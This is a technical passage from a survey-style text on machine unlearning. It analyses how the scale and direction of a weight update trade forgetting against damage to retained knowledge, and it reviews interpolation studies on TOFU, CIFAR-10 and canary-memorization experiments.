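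The Hessian H is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the gradient's entry for weight i changes as weight j increases. A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, but the curvature of the loss along d is a single number, dᵀHd. A large value means that the loss bends upwards sharply. For the retain loss, with Hessian H_r, the number dᵀH_r d is called the retain curvature.

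Together, slope and curvature give a second-order approximation of how much each loss changes at scale α:

forgetting ≈ α(g_f·d) + ½α²(dᵀH_f d)

damage ≈ α(g_r·d) + ½α²(dᵀH_r d)

Forgetting here means the rise in the forget loss, and damage means the rise in the retain loss. *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning* (2025) starts from the same expansion and estimates the retain Hessian of a classifier with a convex loss.

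A developer can find the slope and curvature of the retain loss without computing a Hessian, by evaluating the loss at scales −h, 0 and h. The slope is the loss at h minus the loss at −h, divided by 2h. The curvature is the sum of those two losses minus twice the loss at 0, divided by h². If the retain loss falls by 0.0125 at scale −0.5 and rises by 0.0375 at scale 0.5, the slope is 0.05 and the curvature is 0.10.

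### How forgetting trades against damage

Suppose the forget loss has a slope at θ₀ and the retain loss has none. At small scales α, forgetting is then roughly α(g_f·d) and damage is roughly ½α²(dᵀH_r d). Doubling the scale doubles the forgetting but quadruples the damage, so the damage per unit of forgetting grows with α.

The trade-off is different for a model at a minimum of both losses. Both slopes are zero, both changes grow with α², and the exchange rate between them is the fixed ratio

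dᵀH_f d / dᵀH_r d.

If an update produces 20 units of forgetting for each unit of damage, it does so at every scale. Changing α changes the amount of both but not their ratio, which only a different update direction can improve.

Models trained on the forget and retain sets together usually fall between these cases. Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?*, consider a model at a minimum of the full training loss. If the forget set is a share ρ of the data, then (1 − ρ)g_r + ρg_f = 0 at that point, so the retain slope is −ρ/(1 − ρ) times the forget slope. If the forget set is 10 per cent of the data and the forget slope is 2, the retain slope is −0.22. Moving away from the forget set therefore lowers the retain loss at first, because the original weights were a compromise between the two sets. With the same forget slope and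 a forget set of 1 per cent, the retain slope is −0.02, which is close to the case with no retain slope.

Real runs rarely stop exactly at a minimum, and developers often measure the retain loss on a sample or on held-out text. The measured retain slope can therefore be positive or negative.

### The largest scale within a budget

Suppose a developer will accept a rise of at most ε in the retain loss, and the retain slope is zero. Setting ½α²(dᵀH_r d) equal to ε gives the largest permitted scale:

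α_max = √(2ε / dᵀH_r d).

To first order, the forgetting at that scale is α_max(g_f·d), which equals √(2ε) times

q = (g_f·d) / √(dᵀH_r d).

The number q measures the quality of the direction. Doubling d doubles both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so q stays the same. The permitted scale halves, so the developer ends at the same model. This makes q useful for comparing vectors from different methods, whose lengths may differ greatly. Solving the formula for the damage at a required amount of forgetting F gives F²/(2q²), so doubling q cuts the damage to a quarter for the same amount of forgetting.

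The best direction follows from a change of variables. Assume that the retain loss curves upwards in every direction, so that H_r has an inverse and a square root. Let u = H_r^(1/2)d and v = H_r^(−1/2)g_f. Then g_f·d equals u·v, and √(dᵀH_r d) is the length of u, so q is the length of v times the cosine of the angle between u and v. It is largest when u and v point the same way, which means

d ∝ H_r⁻¹g_f.

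The best possible quality is √(g_fᵀH_r⁻¹g_f).

Multiplying by H_r⁻¹ shrinks the forget gradient wherever the retain loss curves steeply. For example, a model might have two weights, a forget gradient of (1, 1), and a retain loss with curvature 1 for the first weight and 100 for the second. Gradient ascent follows (1, 1), which has a quality of 2/√101, or about 0.20. The best direction is (1, 0.01), which has a quality of about 1.00. Following it loses nearly all the forgetting available from the second weight but still produces about five times as much total forgetting within the same budget.

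In *How Hard Can It Be?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) solve a more general version of the problem in which the retain loss may have a slope. They minimize the second-order damage for a required amount of first-order forgetting. The solution is γH_r⁻¹g_f − H_r⁻¹g_r, where γ depends on the required amount. The second term is a step towards lower retain loss, and it disappears when the retain slope is zero in every direction. They consider this update impractical because of its assumptions and the computation the Hessian requires, and their own method takes many small first-order steps instead.

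Gradient ascent is the steepest route only if step length is measured by Euclidean distance between weights. If length is instead measured by damage to the retain set, the steepest route is H_r⁻¹g_f. *Spectral Unlearning* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) changes the measure of length with less computation, using the matrix structure of a transformer's weights in place of the retain Hessian. The paper tests this by unlearning 10 per cent of TOFU from Llama-3.2-3B, with memorization, privacy and utility combined into one score. With gradient difference, the score rose from 0.38 under AdamW, the standard optimizer, to 0.61 under the best matrix-based optimizer, compared with 0.74 for the retrained model. But Sophia, which does not use the matrix structure, reached 0.58, and with NPO the gain over AdamW was only from 0.72 to 0.73. The choice of geometry seems to matter most when the forgetting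 loss is unbounded.

### A worked example

Suppose a direction has a forget slope of 2, a retain slope of 0.05 and a retain curvature of 0.10. Its damage at scale α is 0.05α + 0.05α². A developer then edits the direction to remove the retain slope and halve the retain curvature, but the edit also reduces the forget slope to 1.8. The damage becomes 0.025α².

| Scale α | Forgetting, first direction | Damage, first direction | Forgetting, edited direction | Damage, edited direction |
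|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.10 | 1.8 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 0.30 | 3.6 | 0.10 |
| 3.46 | 6.9 | 0.77 | 6.2 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 1.00 | 7.2 | 0.40 |

With a budget of 0.30, the first direction can be scaled by 2 and the edited one by 3.46. First-order forgetting rises from 4 to 6.2, even though the edited direction produces less forgetting at any given scale. Comparing the two only at scale 1 would show that the edit slightly reduces both forgetting and damage, but would leave out most of its benefit.

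Neither change achieves this alone. With the forget slope at 1.8, removing only the retain slope would allow 4.4 units of forgetting, and halving only the curvature would allow 4.7.

Methods that remove the harmful part of a direction make this kind of exchange, but they remove only the first-order damage. *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026) constructs a step with no first-order effect on the retain loss and bounds the remaining damage by the curvature of that loss. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) proves that when a step has no first-order effect on a loss, the leading remaining change grows with the square of the step size. Such a direction can therefore still do serious damage at a large scale.

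Removing the slope also reduces forgetting somewhat. Chen and colleagues show that when the angle φ between the forget and retain gradients is below 90 degrees, a small step of length R can achieve at most R‖g_f‖ sin φ of forgetting without raising the retain loss to first order, where ‖g_f‖ is the length of the forget gradient. The step keeps 90 per cent of the forgetting at 64 degrees, half at 30 degrees, and none when the gradients point the same way.

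### Where the retrained model lies

The direction H_r⁻¹g_f has a second justification. Wu and colleagues show that, for a model at a minimum of the full training loss, the step from the original weights to the retrained ones is approximately

ρ/(1 − ρ) · H_r⁻¹g_f.

Locally, the direction that gives the most forgetting for a given amount of damage is therefore also the direction of retraining. The match is exact in linear regression, where Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026) prove in *Loss is Not Behavior* that a single step of this kind ends at the retrained model.

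Choosing the largest scale that leaves the retain objective no higher than its original value can overshoot the retrained model. In linear regression, let d be the full step from the original model to the retrained one, so that scale 1 gives the retrained model. Along this line, the retain objective is a parabola with its minimum at scale 1, so it returns to its original value at scale 2, where the forget loss is higher than at scale 1. A developer following this rule would choose scale 2, which moves every output twice as far as retraining would.

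Matching the retrained model's forget loss is not a reliable rule either. Zhao and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST and made it forget a class with several gradient-based methods. Models with the same forget loss could behave very differently from one another on the forget set, and all could differ substantially from the retrained model.

In their analysis, scaling a finished update also behaves differently from strengthening the forget term during training. Consider gradient difference in linear regression with one forget example. Let s be the weight on the forget term times the example's leverage, divided by the number of training examples. Leverage is xᵀH_r⁻¹x for an example with inputs x, and it is high when the retain data contain little information about that example. At the solution, the model's prediction for the forget example differs from the retrained model's by s/(1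 − s) times the retrained model's own error. At s = 0.5 the gap equals that error, at 0.9 it is nine times as large, and at 1 the objective no longer has a minimum. Scaling a fixed vector in the same model moves every prediction by an amount proportional to α. A developer can therefore raise α in equal steps and get equal changes in predictions, at least in a linear model, whereas a small increase in the forget weight can change predictions abruptly.

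The retraining formula is much less reliable for neural networks. If the Hessian is singular (has no inverse) or the loss curves downwards in some directions, practitioners add a damping term before inverting it. Wu and colleagues point out that the result is then no longer the displacement that retraining would produce. They also tested the formula indirectly, by changing training images so that ordinary updates would move the weights in roughly the direction it gives. This failed as a deletion method for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in all three runs. The experiment did not apply the vector to the weights directly, so it is only weak evidence against doing so.

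### Where the expansion fails

The approximation holds only for small steps. Chen and colleagues bound the relative error of the first-order estimate for one gradient step by half the learning rate times the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the maximum curvature of the loss. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and an eigenvalue of at most 200, which is typical for standard image datasets, the error is at most 1 per cent. A step a hundred times longer would raise the bound to 100 per cent. An unlearning direction is the sum of all the steps in a training run, and extrapolation multiplies that sum again, so the 1 per cent bound doesn't apply to it.

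The two-weight model from the first section shows the effect. Its forget loss is log(1 + e^(−w₁)), with w₁ = 3 − 2α. At scale 2, the second-order approximation gives a rise of 0.55 in the forget loss, while the true rise is 1.26. The retain loss is exactly quadratic, so its approximation is exact at every scale.

Saturated outputs can even reverse the prediction that each step has less effect than the last. If the model had started with higher confidence in the fact, with w₁ = 7, the same direction would give these results.

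| Scale α | Probability of the true answer | Loss on the retain set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.999 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 4.00 |

The first two units of scale lower the probability by less than 0.05, and the next two lower it by 0.68. Forgetting per unit of damage is about five times higher over the second two units. A developer who tried only small scales could conclude that the direction doesn't work. At much larger scales the output saturates again. The loss keeps rising, but the probability is already near zero, so increasing the scale further adds damage and almost no forgetting.

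Many of the scores that developers report are not losses. Accuracy changes only when the most likely answer changes, and ROUGE-L changes only when the generated words change, so either can stay flat and then jump as the scale increases. TOFU's forget quality peaks at the retrained model, so a straight line can't describe it. The slope and curvature of the losses can show which direction to prefer and roughly where damage will begin, but finding the best scale for these scores requires testing a range of scales.

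### Models that fit every example

The derivation above also needs a nonzero forget gradient, but this gradient may be close to zero in a model that has memorized its training data. *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) studies models with enough weights to fit every training example exactly. Each example's loss is then at its lowest value, so both g_f and g_r are zero. Block and colleagues prove that any edit built from these gradients at the original weights leaves the model unchanged, apart from any random noise the method adds. Scaling the gradient update doesn't help because the update is still zero.

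The retain loss doesn't help choose an update in this setting, because the original model already minimizes it, as do many other models. For squared loss, any small step perpendicular to the gradients of the model's outputs on all the retain examples has zero retain curvature. If such a step has any forget curvature, the exchange rate from the second-order formula is infinite, so the formula cannot rank these steps.

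Block and colleagues therefore define the unlearned model as the simplest one that still fits the retain set, for example the one with the smallest weights. Their method searches for this model using steps perpendicular to the retain-output gradients. This finds the exact solution for linear models, but in networks such steps preserve the retain outputs only to first order. The method therefore penalizes large steps and alternates the edit with ordinary training on retain data.

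Language models do not fit all their text exactly, because the next word is often uncertain, but they can come close on a small fine-tuning set. For a yes-or-no answer, the gradient of the log loss with respect to the model's raw score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the true answer, so it falls from 0.05 at p = 0.95 to 0.001 at p = 0.999. This helps explain why reversal works badly on data the model already knows. When the gradients are this small, the random effects of the fine-tuning run make up more of the vector, and a larger scale amplifies them too.

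### Weight disentanglement

Slope and curvature describe the model only near θ₀. A direction is safe at larger scales only if the model's outputs on retained data stay the same well beyond that neighbourhood. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, call the ideal version of this property weight disentanglement. Suppose several tasks have non-overlapping inputs and each has its own task vector τ_t. A model f is disentangled if, after any combination Σα_tτ_t is added to θ₀, its outputs on inputs from task t are the same as if only α_tτ_t had been added, and its outputs on inputs outside all the tasks are unchanged.

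- On inputs from task t, the output is the same as if only α_tτ_t had been added.
- On inputs from none of the tasks, the output is the same as the original model's.

For unlearning, this means that subtracting one task's vector doesn't change the model's behavior on other inputs, at any scale in the range where the property holds. The retain slope, retain curvature and all higher-order terms are then zero. The property confines the effects to the task's own inputs, but it doesn't guarantee that the model forgets the task well.

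Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measure departures from the ideal by adding two task vectors to a model and comparing its predictions on each task with those of a model that has only that task's vector. The disentanglement error is the sum of the disagreement rates on the two tasks. For CLIP ViT-B/32, this error was small near the original weights and grew once both scales exceeded 1. In their view, this is why the best scale in task arithmetic is usually below 1. The measure counts only changes in the predicted class, so it misses a loss of confidence that leaves the top answer the same.

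They also tested whether unlearning a task does less damage to other tasks when the network is linear in its weights. They replaced CLIP with its first-order expansion around the original weights, which makes the change in every output proportional to the scale. The table gives average accuracy over eight tasks, with the scale chosen to keep about 95 per cent of the original accuracy on ImageNet.

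| Version | ViT-B/32, task to forget (%) | ViT-B/32, ImageNet (%) | ViT-L/14, task to forget (%) | ViT-L/14, ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.4 | 63.4 | 64.4 | 75.5 |
| Ordinary vector, ordinary network | 24.0 | 60.7 | 18.0 | 72.5 |
| Ordinary vector, linearized network | 14.8 | 60.3 | 12.1 | 71.8 |
| Vector trained in the linearized network | 10.9 | 60.8 | 7.9 | 72.5 |

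The task vectors in the second and third rows come from the same fine-tuning runs, so the improvement between the rows comes from how the network responds to the vectors. The linearized network was also disentangled over a wider range of scales. But the developer has to deploy the linearized version, which takes a constant factor more compute to run. It also performs worse on individual tasks, though fine-tuning in the linearized network closes most of the gap.

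Disentanglement appears to come from pretraining. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned a randomly initialised ViT-B/32 on single tasks, it reached an average accuracy of 48.5 per cent, but summing the task vectors gave only 5.5 per cent, about the same as the untrained network. Mozafari and colleagues similarly found that subtracting a proxy vector repairs pretrained models much better than models trained from scratch.

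Disentanglement also depends on how the task vector is built. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) treats the pretrained model and the method of building task vectors as separate sources of disentanglement. *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only* (2024) reports disentanglement over a wider range of scales when fine-tuning changes only the attention modules, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different positions in the input.

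The definition of disentanglement assumes inputs that do not overlap. This is reasonable for pictures of cars and handwritten digits, but less so for TOFU, where the questions about forgotten and retained authors have the same form and differ mainly in the names. Low disentanglement error on CLIP tasks is therefore little evidence of how far a vector can be scaled on TOFU.

### When the tasks are related

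*When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens when the task to forget resembles a task to keep. Its theorem covers a one-layer transformer with one attention head. Each task is a yes-or-no classification that depends on whether a certain pattern or its opposite occurs more often in the input. The correlation r between the patterns of two tasks is positive if learning one task helps with the other, negative if it hurts, and zero if the tasks are unrelated.

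Li and colleagues start with a model that has learned the first task but not the second. They subtract α times the second task's vector and ask when the resulting model does well on the first task and badly on the second.

- For unrelated tasks (r = 0), any α from 0 upwards works, but the bound on the first task's error grows in proportion to α.
- For contradictory tasks (r < 0), α must lie between a small positive minimum and a ceiling of order 1/r².
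- For aligned tasks (r > 0), the theorem gives no positive α that works. The scales it allows are zero and small negative values, and only if the tasks are not too similar.

Scaling the update by zero counts as success in some of these cases because the starting model never learned the second task. The theorem therefore shows when subtraction keeps one task unlearned without harming another, which is easier than removing knowledge the starting model already has.

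Li and colleagues checked the pattern with a small vision transformer on coloured digits. The model had to tell odd digits from even ones, and the two tasks differed in how well colour predicted the answer. They picked the scale that gave the largest gap in accuracy between the tasks.

| Relation between the tasks | Best scale α | Accuracy on the task to keep (%) | Accuracy on the task to forget (%) |
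|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.6 | 95.0 | 50.3 |
| Aligned | 0 | 95.2 | 90.5 |
| Contradictory | 1.0 | 94.2 | 5.0 |

For the aligned tasks, subtracting the vector at any scale tested was no better than leaving it out. For the unrelated tasks, accuracy fell to chance. For the contradictory tasks, it fell to 5 per cent, which is too far below chance to count as stronger forgetting. In that experiment, red meant odd 95 per cent of the time in one task and even 95 per cent of the time in the other. A model that used only colour would score 95 per cent on one task and 5 per cent on the other, almost exactly the observed result. The best scale was the largest subtraction tested, so the true optimum may lie beyond it.

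Li and colleagues report that an unlearning task with the language model Phi-1.5 supported their theory. In practice, most privacy requests are difficult because they resemble the aligned case. One author's biography has much in common with another's, so subtracting what the model learned from the first will tend to remove skills it needs for the second.

### Changing entanglement in the model itself

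The theory attributes damage to structure that forgotten and retained knowledge share inside the network. Earlier experiments varied the data or the unlearning method, so other differences could have explained their results. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) kept the data and the method fixed and varied the model.

They trained six language models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, with biology articles (3.7 per cent of the text) as the forget set. In each layer, they reserved the weights of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units for biology. During part of the training, biology articles could change only these weights, and the weights were switched off for a tenth of the other articles. The six models used this procedure for 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent of training.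 Using it for longer moved the models' internal representations of biology and other text further apart on three measures of distance, with the largest change between 40 and 60 per cent.

Wybitul and colleagues then ran three unlearning methods on every model and compared the retain damage once the forget loss had risen by 0.4, which makes each true token about a third less likely on average. With a weighted form of gradient ascent, the most entangled model had roughly four times the retain damage of the most separated ones. The ratio was about the same with RMU, which scrambles the model's internal representations of forget-set text. The third method pushes the weights away from their original values while training on retain data. With this method the ratio was only 1.3, and the differences between models were within the margin of error.

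If damage grew purely with the square of forgetting, a fourfold reduction in damage would correspond to a doubling of the direction's quality q, and a 1.3-fold reduction to an increase in q of about 14 per cent. The experiment did not measure curvature or scale any vector, so it supports the theory's account of damage but does not test its formula. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the special training may also have changed other properties of the models.

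Separating biology from unrelated topics did not fully protect closely related subjects. Unlearning damaged performance on articles about medicine, chemistry and the environment more than on other non-biology articles, partly because the retain set did not include them. The more separated models still did better on these articles with two of the unlearning methods, but the result for RMU was unclear. Retain curvature measured on general text can therefore be low even when the update harms performance on related subjects, so a developer who wants to protect medicine while removing biology needs to measure damage on medical text.

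## Scaling the update down: interpolation between two models

An unlearning run often damages knowledge that the developer wanted to keep. The developer can recover some utility by multiplying the run's weight change by a scale between 0 and 1, but this also reduces forgetting. The tradeoff should be good when the retain loss has zero slope at the original weights, because damage then shrinks faster than forgetting as the scale decreases. Two experiments on language models found useful models between the original and unlearned weights, but an experiment on an image classifier found none.

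### Model mixing and the retention rule

Wang and colleagues call interpolation "model mixing". They made Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B forget 5 per cent of TOFU with four methods: gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO, and preference optimization, which trains the model to answer forget-set questions with phrases such as "I don't know". They then mixed the weights from before and after each run and measured extraction strength across the range of scales. On both the forget set and the retain set, extraction strength changed smoothly and mostly in one direction as the scale rose.

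They wanted a way to compare methods that fail differently. In their runs, gradient ascent removed more of the forget set and NPO preserved more of everything else, so neither was clearly better. Their solution was to bring every method to about the same retain score and then compare how much of the forget set was left. For each method, they look for the largest scale from 0 to 1 at which

E_r(θ₀ + αd) > τ·E_r(θ₀),

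where E_r is extraction strength on retain questions and τ is the share of the original score that the model must keep. They set τ to 0.95 for Phi-1.5 and 0.90 for Llama-2-7B, and measured retention on 400 questions that they had left out of the unlearning runs. Because the retain score falls fairly steadily with the scale, a binary search can find the limit in a few evaluations.

A developer could instead rerun unlearning with new settings until the retain score reached the desired level. Wang and colleagues found the results too sensitive to the settings for this to work reliably, and each attempt requires another run.

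Mixing can recover a usable model from one that unlearning has ruined. Gradient ascent on the 1 per cent forget set reduced Llama-2-7B's extraction strength on retain questions from 0.83 to almost zero. Mixing that model with the original raised it to 0.75. Extraction strength on the forget set was 0.13 for the mixture, compared with 0.80 before unlearning.

### How the rule changes the ranking of methods

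The table gives extraction strengths for gradient ascent and NPO on Llama-2-7B before and after Wang and colleagues applied the rule. The original model scored 0.828 on retain questions and between 0.774 and 0.831 on the three forget sets.

| Forget set | Method | Retain score before | Forget score before | Retain score after | Forget score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.754 | 0.133 |
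| 1% | NPO | 0.498 | 0.120 | 0.738 | 0.254 |
| 5% | Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.778 | 0.703 |
| 5% | NPO | 0.499 | 0.089 | 0.721 | 0.110 |
| 10% | Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.702 | 0.492 |
| 10% | NPO | 0.694 | 0.162 | 0.777 | 0.370 |

Before mixing, gradient ascent had the lowest possible forget score on every split, but the model was useless. After mixing, NPO forgot more than gradient ascent on the two larger forget sets. On the 5 per cent set, restoring the gradient-ascent model to an acceptable retain score also recovered nearly all the knowledge it was supposed to lose.

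This is weaker evidence for NPO than it seems. On Phi-1.5, NPO caused more forgetting on the 1 per cent set and gradient ascent caused more on the other two, so each method did better in three of the six comparisons. With paraphrased questions, NPO did better in five of the six. Wang and colleagues suspect that gradient ascent's good scores on the original wording come partly from overfitting to it.

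The version of NPO in this comparison also includes a penalty for changing the model's predictions on retain data, which plain gradient ascent lacks. Wang and colleagues also tested gradient ascent with the same kind of penalty. On Llama-2-7B, its retain scores after mixing were within 0.005 of NPO's on all three splits, so the forget scores can be compared directly. Penalized gradient ascent had forget scores of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.28, compared with 0.25, 0.11 and 0.37 for NPO. Most of NPO's advantage over plain gradient ascent on the larger sets therefore seems to come from the retain penalty. On Phi-1.5, NPO did as well as penalized gradient ascent or better.

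Several of the published scores miss the retention target. Gradient ascent on the 10 per cent set kept only 85 per cent of Llama-2-7B's original retain score, below the required 90, possibly because the published search procedure returns the last scale it tested, whether or not that scale passed. On the 5 per cent set, gradient ascent kept 94 per cent of the original retain score and NPO kept 87, which allowed NPO to forget more.

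The scores are noisy too. Two of the paper's tuning tables include NPO with the same settings on the 5 per cent set, but its forget score after mixing is 0.50 in one and 0.61 in the other. Differences of about 0.1 between methods therefore mean little.

A method's rank can also depend on how much retention the developer asks for. Wang and colleagues state that the ranking stays the same for every value of τ they tried, but in their figures for Llama-2-7B, gradient ascent and NPO swap ranks.

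| Share of the retain score required | Forget score, gradient ascent | Forget score, NPO |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.122 | 0.189 |
| 60% | 0.158 | 0.281 |
| 90% | 0.701 | 0.116 |

Gradient ascent produces more forgetting when the developer can tolerate a large loss of utility, and NPO produces more when the model must stay close to its original utility. NPO's lowest forget score comes at the strictest setting, which is odd because a stricter requirement can only lead to a smaller scale, and a smaller scale should leave more of the forget set intact. Either forgetting increases less steadily with scale than the paper suggests, or the table's rows come from different runs. A full trade-off curve for each method would be more informative than a ranking at one value of τ.

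Interpolation changes how far the model moves along the line between the two models, but not the direction of that line. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *GRU* that model mixing therefore restores general performance only by undoing some of the unlearning. Their method instead changes the gradients during the unlearning run.

The choice of endpoint matters as much as the scale. Wang and colleagues ran penalized gradient ascent on the 5 per cent set for different lengths of time, then applied the rule to each result. The two-epoch run gave a better mixture than the five-epoch run on both measures.

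| Length of the run | Retain score after mixing | Forget score after mixing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 epoch | 0.742 | 0.581 |
| 2 epochs | 0.793 | 0.023 |
| 5 epochs | 0.721 | 0.095 |

Scaling down the five-epoch update did not reproduce the two-epoch model, so the later epochs must have changed the update's direction as well as making it longer. A more aggressive run, with ten times the usual learning rate on the 10 per cent set, gave an even worse result. The search returned a mixture with a forget score of 0.94, higher than the original model's 0.83.

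### Going back towards the base model

Interpolation can also weaken memorization without first running an unlearning method. If a developer has fine-tuned a model on text that turns out to contain secrets, the base model from before fine-tuning can serve as the model without them. The direction is then the base weights minus the fine-tuned weights, so scale 0 gives the fine-tuned model and scale 1 gives the base model.

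Pandey, in *Cheap Forgetting*, tested this with Llama-3.2-1B. The fine-tuning corpus contained 100 planted 16-digit numbers, called canaries, whose only purpose was to show whether the model memorized them. Pandey used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and learns a small update made from the product of two thin matrices. Moving towards the base model just means shrinking that product. (Multiplying both matrices by 0.5 would shrink it to a quarter, so only one of them should be scaled.)

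The fine-tuned model leaked 97 per cent of the canaries. Halving the weight update, which puts the weights midway between those of the base and fine-tuned models, reduced this to zero. It also lowered the loss on held-out text from 2.39 to 2.20, the same as the base model's.

Early stopping, which ends fine-tuning before the model has memorized much, is the obvious alternative and takes little compute. Pandey found that when both models had a held-out loss of about 2.25, the interpolated model revealed 7 per cent of the canaries and the early-stopped model 71 per cent.

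A tenfold difference in extracted strings can come from a much smaller difference in what the model has memorized, because an attacker who needs all 16 digits fails if the model gets one wrong. If the model got each digit right independently with the same probability, 71 per cent extraction would correspond to about 98 per cent accuracy per digit, and 7 per cent extraction to about 85 per cent. At 70 per cent accuracy per digit, an attacker would expect to extract only 0.3 complete strings out of 100. A model that had memorized none of the canaries would still get about 10 per cent of the digits right. The model at the halfway point could therefore retain much of what it memorized even though no complete strings were extracted, and an attacker who already had part of a number might exploit this.

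Held-out loss was an easy test of utility because fine-tuning had made it worse. Moving back towards the base model was bound to improve it, and the base model did as well as the halfway mixture. A developer who cared only about held-out loss could discard the fine-tuned model. A harder test would be a skill that the model gained from fine-tuning. Halving the update weakens that skill as well as the memory of the canaries, because it moves the weights back towards the base model, which learned neither.

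The experiment covers one small model and one artificial kind of secret, random digits. These digits have no connection to anything else in the corpus, whereas a person's biography shares words and facts with many other documents. Pandey presents the method as an empirical mitigation without a formal privacy guarantee. The method is still worth trying when a recent fine-tune introduced the sensitive text and the developer has kept the base model, because it needs no forget set and no further training.

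### A straight path that did not help

*Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning* (Shi and Wang, 2026) found the opposite on images. Shi and Wang trained PreResNet-110, a 110-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and made it forget a random 10 per cent of the training images. They then interpolated between the original model and each of three unlearned models, which were produced by further training on the retain set alone, training on the forget images with random labels, and gradient ascent. In all three cases, the best model on the line was the unlearned endpoint.

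They had more success with a curve. Research on mode connectivity has found that two trained networks can have a region of high loss on the straight line between them and still be joined by a curve along which the loss stays low. Shi and Wang use a quadratic Bézier curve,

φ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₀ + 2t(1 − t)θ_c + t²θ_p,

where θ_p is the unlearned endpoint, t runs from 0 to 1, and θ_c is a third set of weights that pulls the curve to one side. If θ_c is exactly halfway between the two endpoints, the curve is the straight line.

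The method finds θ_c through a second round of unlearning. For each batch of data, it picks a random t, computes the model at that point on the curve, and updates only θ_c to lower that model's retain loss and raise its forget loss. In the preferred version, the weight on the forget loss falls to zero whenever the model's accuracy on the forget images drops to the original model's accuracy on validation images, which prevents over-forgetting. To speed up training, the method also freezes the blocks of parameters that matter most to the retain set and many of those that matter little to the forget set.

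The table compares each endpoint with the best point on its curve. The gap is the average distance from a retrained model on four measures: accuracy on the forget, retain and test images, and the share of forget images that a membership attack classifies as unseen. NegGrad+ is a version of gradient difference, and SFRon takes the curvature of the retain loss into account.

| Endpoint method | Error on forget images (%) | Retain accuracy (%) | Gap at the endpoint | Gap on the curve |
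|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on the retain set | 0.42 | 99.93 | 6.57 | 3.37 |
| Random labels | 4.14 | 99.69 | 2.70 | 1.46 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.06 | 99.97 | 7.31 | 3.45 |
| NegGrad+ | 7.03 | 98.63 | 2.97 | 1.00 |
| SFRon | 14.07 | 92.86 | 4.65 | 2.57 |
| *Retrained model* | *10.54* | *99.98* | *0* | |

The curve reduced the gap for every method. With NegGrad+, the search increased the total running time from about 3 minutes to 7, compared with 106 minutes for retraining.

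Shi and Wang attribute the improvement to leaving the straight line, but any single point on the curve is also a fixed vector added to the original weights. Rearranging the formula gives

φ(t) − θ₀ = 2t(1 − t)(θ_c − θ₀) + t²(θ_p − θ₀).

At t = 0.8, for example, the model is the original plus 0.64 times the first unlearning update and 0.32 times the update that leads to θ_c. A straight line from the original model in this combined direction reaches the same model. The advantage therefore comes from the extra training, which finds a second direction to combine with the first. The experiment is good evidence that the original direction could be improved, but it does not show that finding a model to deploy requires following a curve.

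Their theoretical argument for a path has a similar weakness. Different forget-set examples may be best forgotten at different points in a run, so one stopping point cannot suit them all. Shi and Wang calculate that, if the best epoch for each of 100 examples were random and independent over 10 epochs, a developer would need about 3 × 10⁹⁹ separately trained models for a 95 per cent chance that one suited every example. They acknowledge that the best epochs are probably correlated in practice. More importantly, a developer who chooses one point on a path still deploys a single model for every example, so the path does not let each example be forgotten at its own best point. A path does make it easy to change the strength of forgetting later, for instance if the forgotten material turns out to be more dangerous than expected.

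### Why the results disagree

The studies used different standards of success, but this does not explain their disagreement. Wang and colleagues wanted the lowest forget score for a fixed level of retention, while Shi and Wang wanted the closest match to a retrained model. In the image experiment, both standards select the endpoints of the three straight lines, at scale 1. All three endpoints had a retain accuracy above 99.6 per cent, so Wang and colleagues' rule would have accepted them even with τ at 0.95.

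A better explanation is how far each run had gone. The retrained classifier got 10.54 per cent of the forget images wrong, while the three endpoints got between 0.06 and 4.14 per cent wrong, so all three had forgotten too little. Moving back towards the original model could only make that worse, and they had lost almost no retain accuracy to recover. Gradient ascent had barely changed the classifier's answers, but on Llama-2-7B it had destroyed the model's retain score, so there was a great deal to recover.

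Shi and Wang suggest that a region of high loss separates the original model from the unlearned ones. They may be right, but the result could also occur without such a region. Even if accuracy changed smoothly along the line, the best model would be at the end of the line whenever the run had stopped short of the target.

Their test of saved checkpoints fits this explanation. They trained with random labels for 15 epochs, which forgot too little, and for 20 epochs, which forgot too much. Some earlier checkpoints from the longer run were closer to the retrained model than its last one, but none from the shorter run were. The best earlier checkpoint had an average gap from the retrained model of 1.04 on the three accuracy measures, compared with 0.43 for the best point on the curve. Checkpoints lie along the path of training rather than on a straight line between two models, but they show that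 returning to an earlier one helps only after a run has forgotten too much. Interpolating from the SFRon endpoint, which had more error on the forget images than the retrained model and had lost 7 points of retain accuracy, would be a more direct test.

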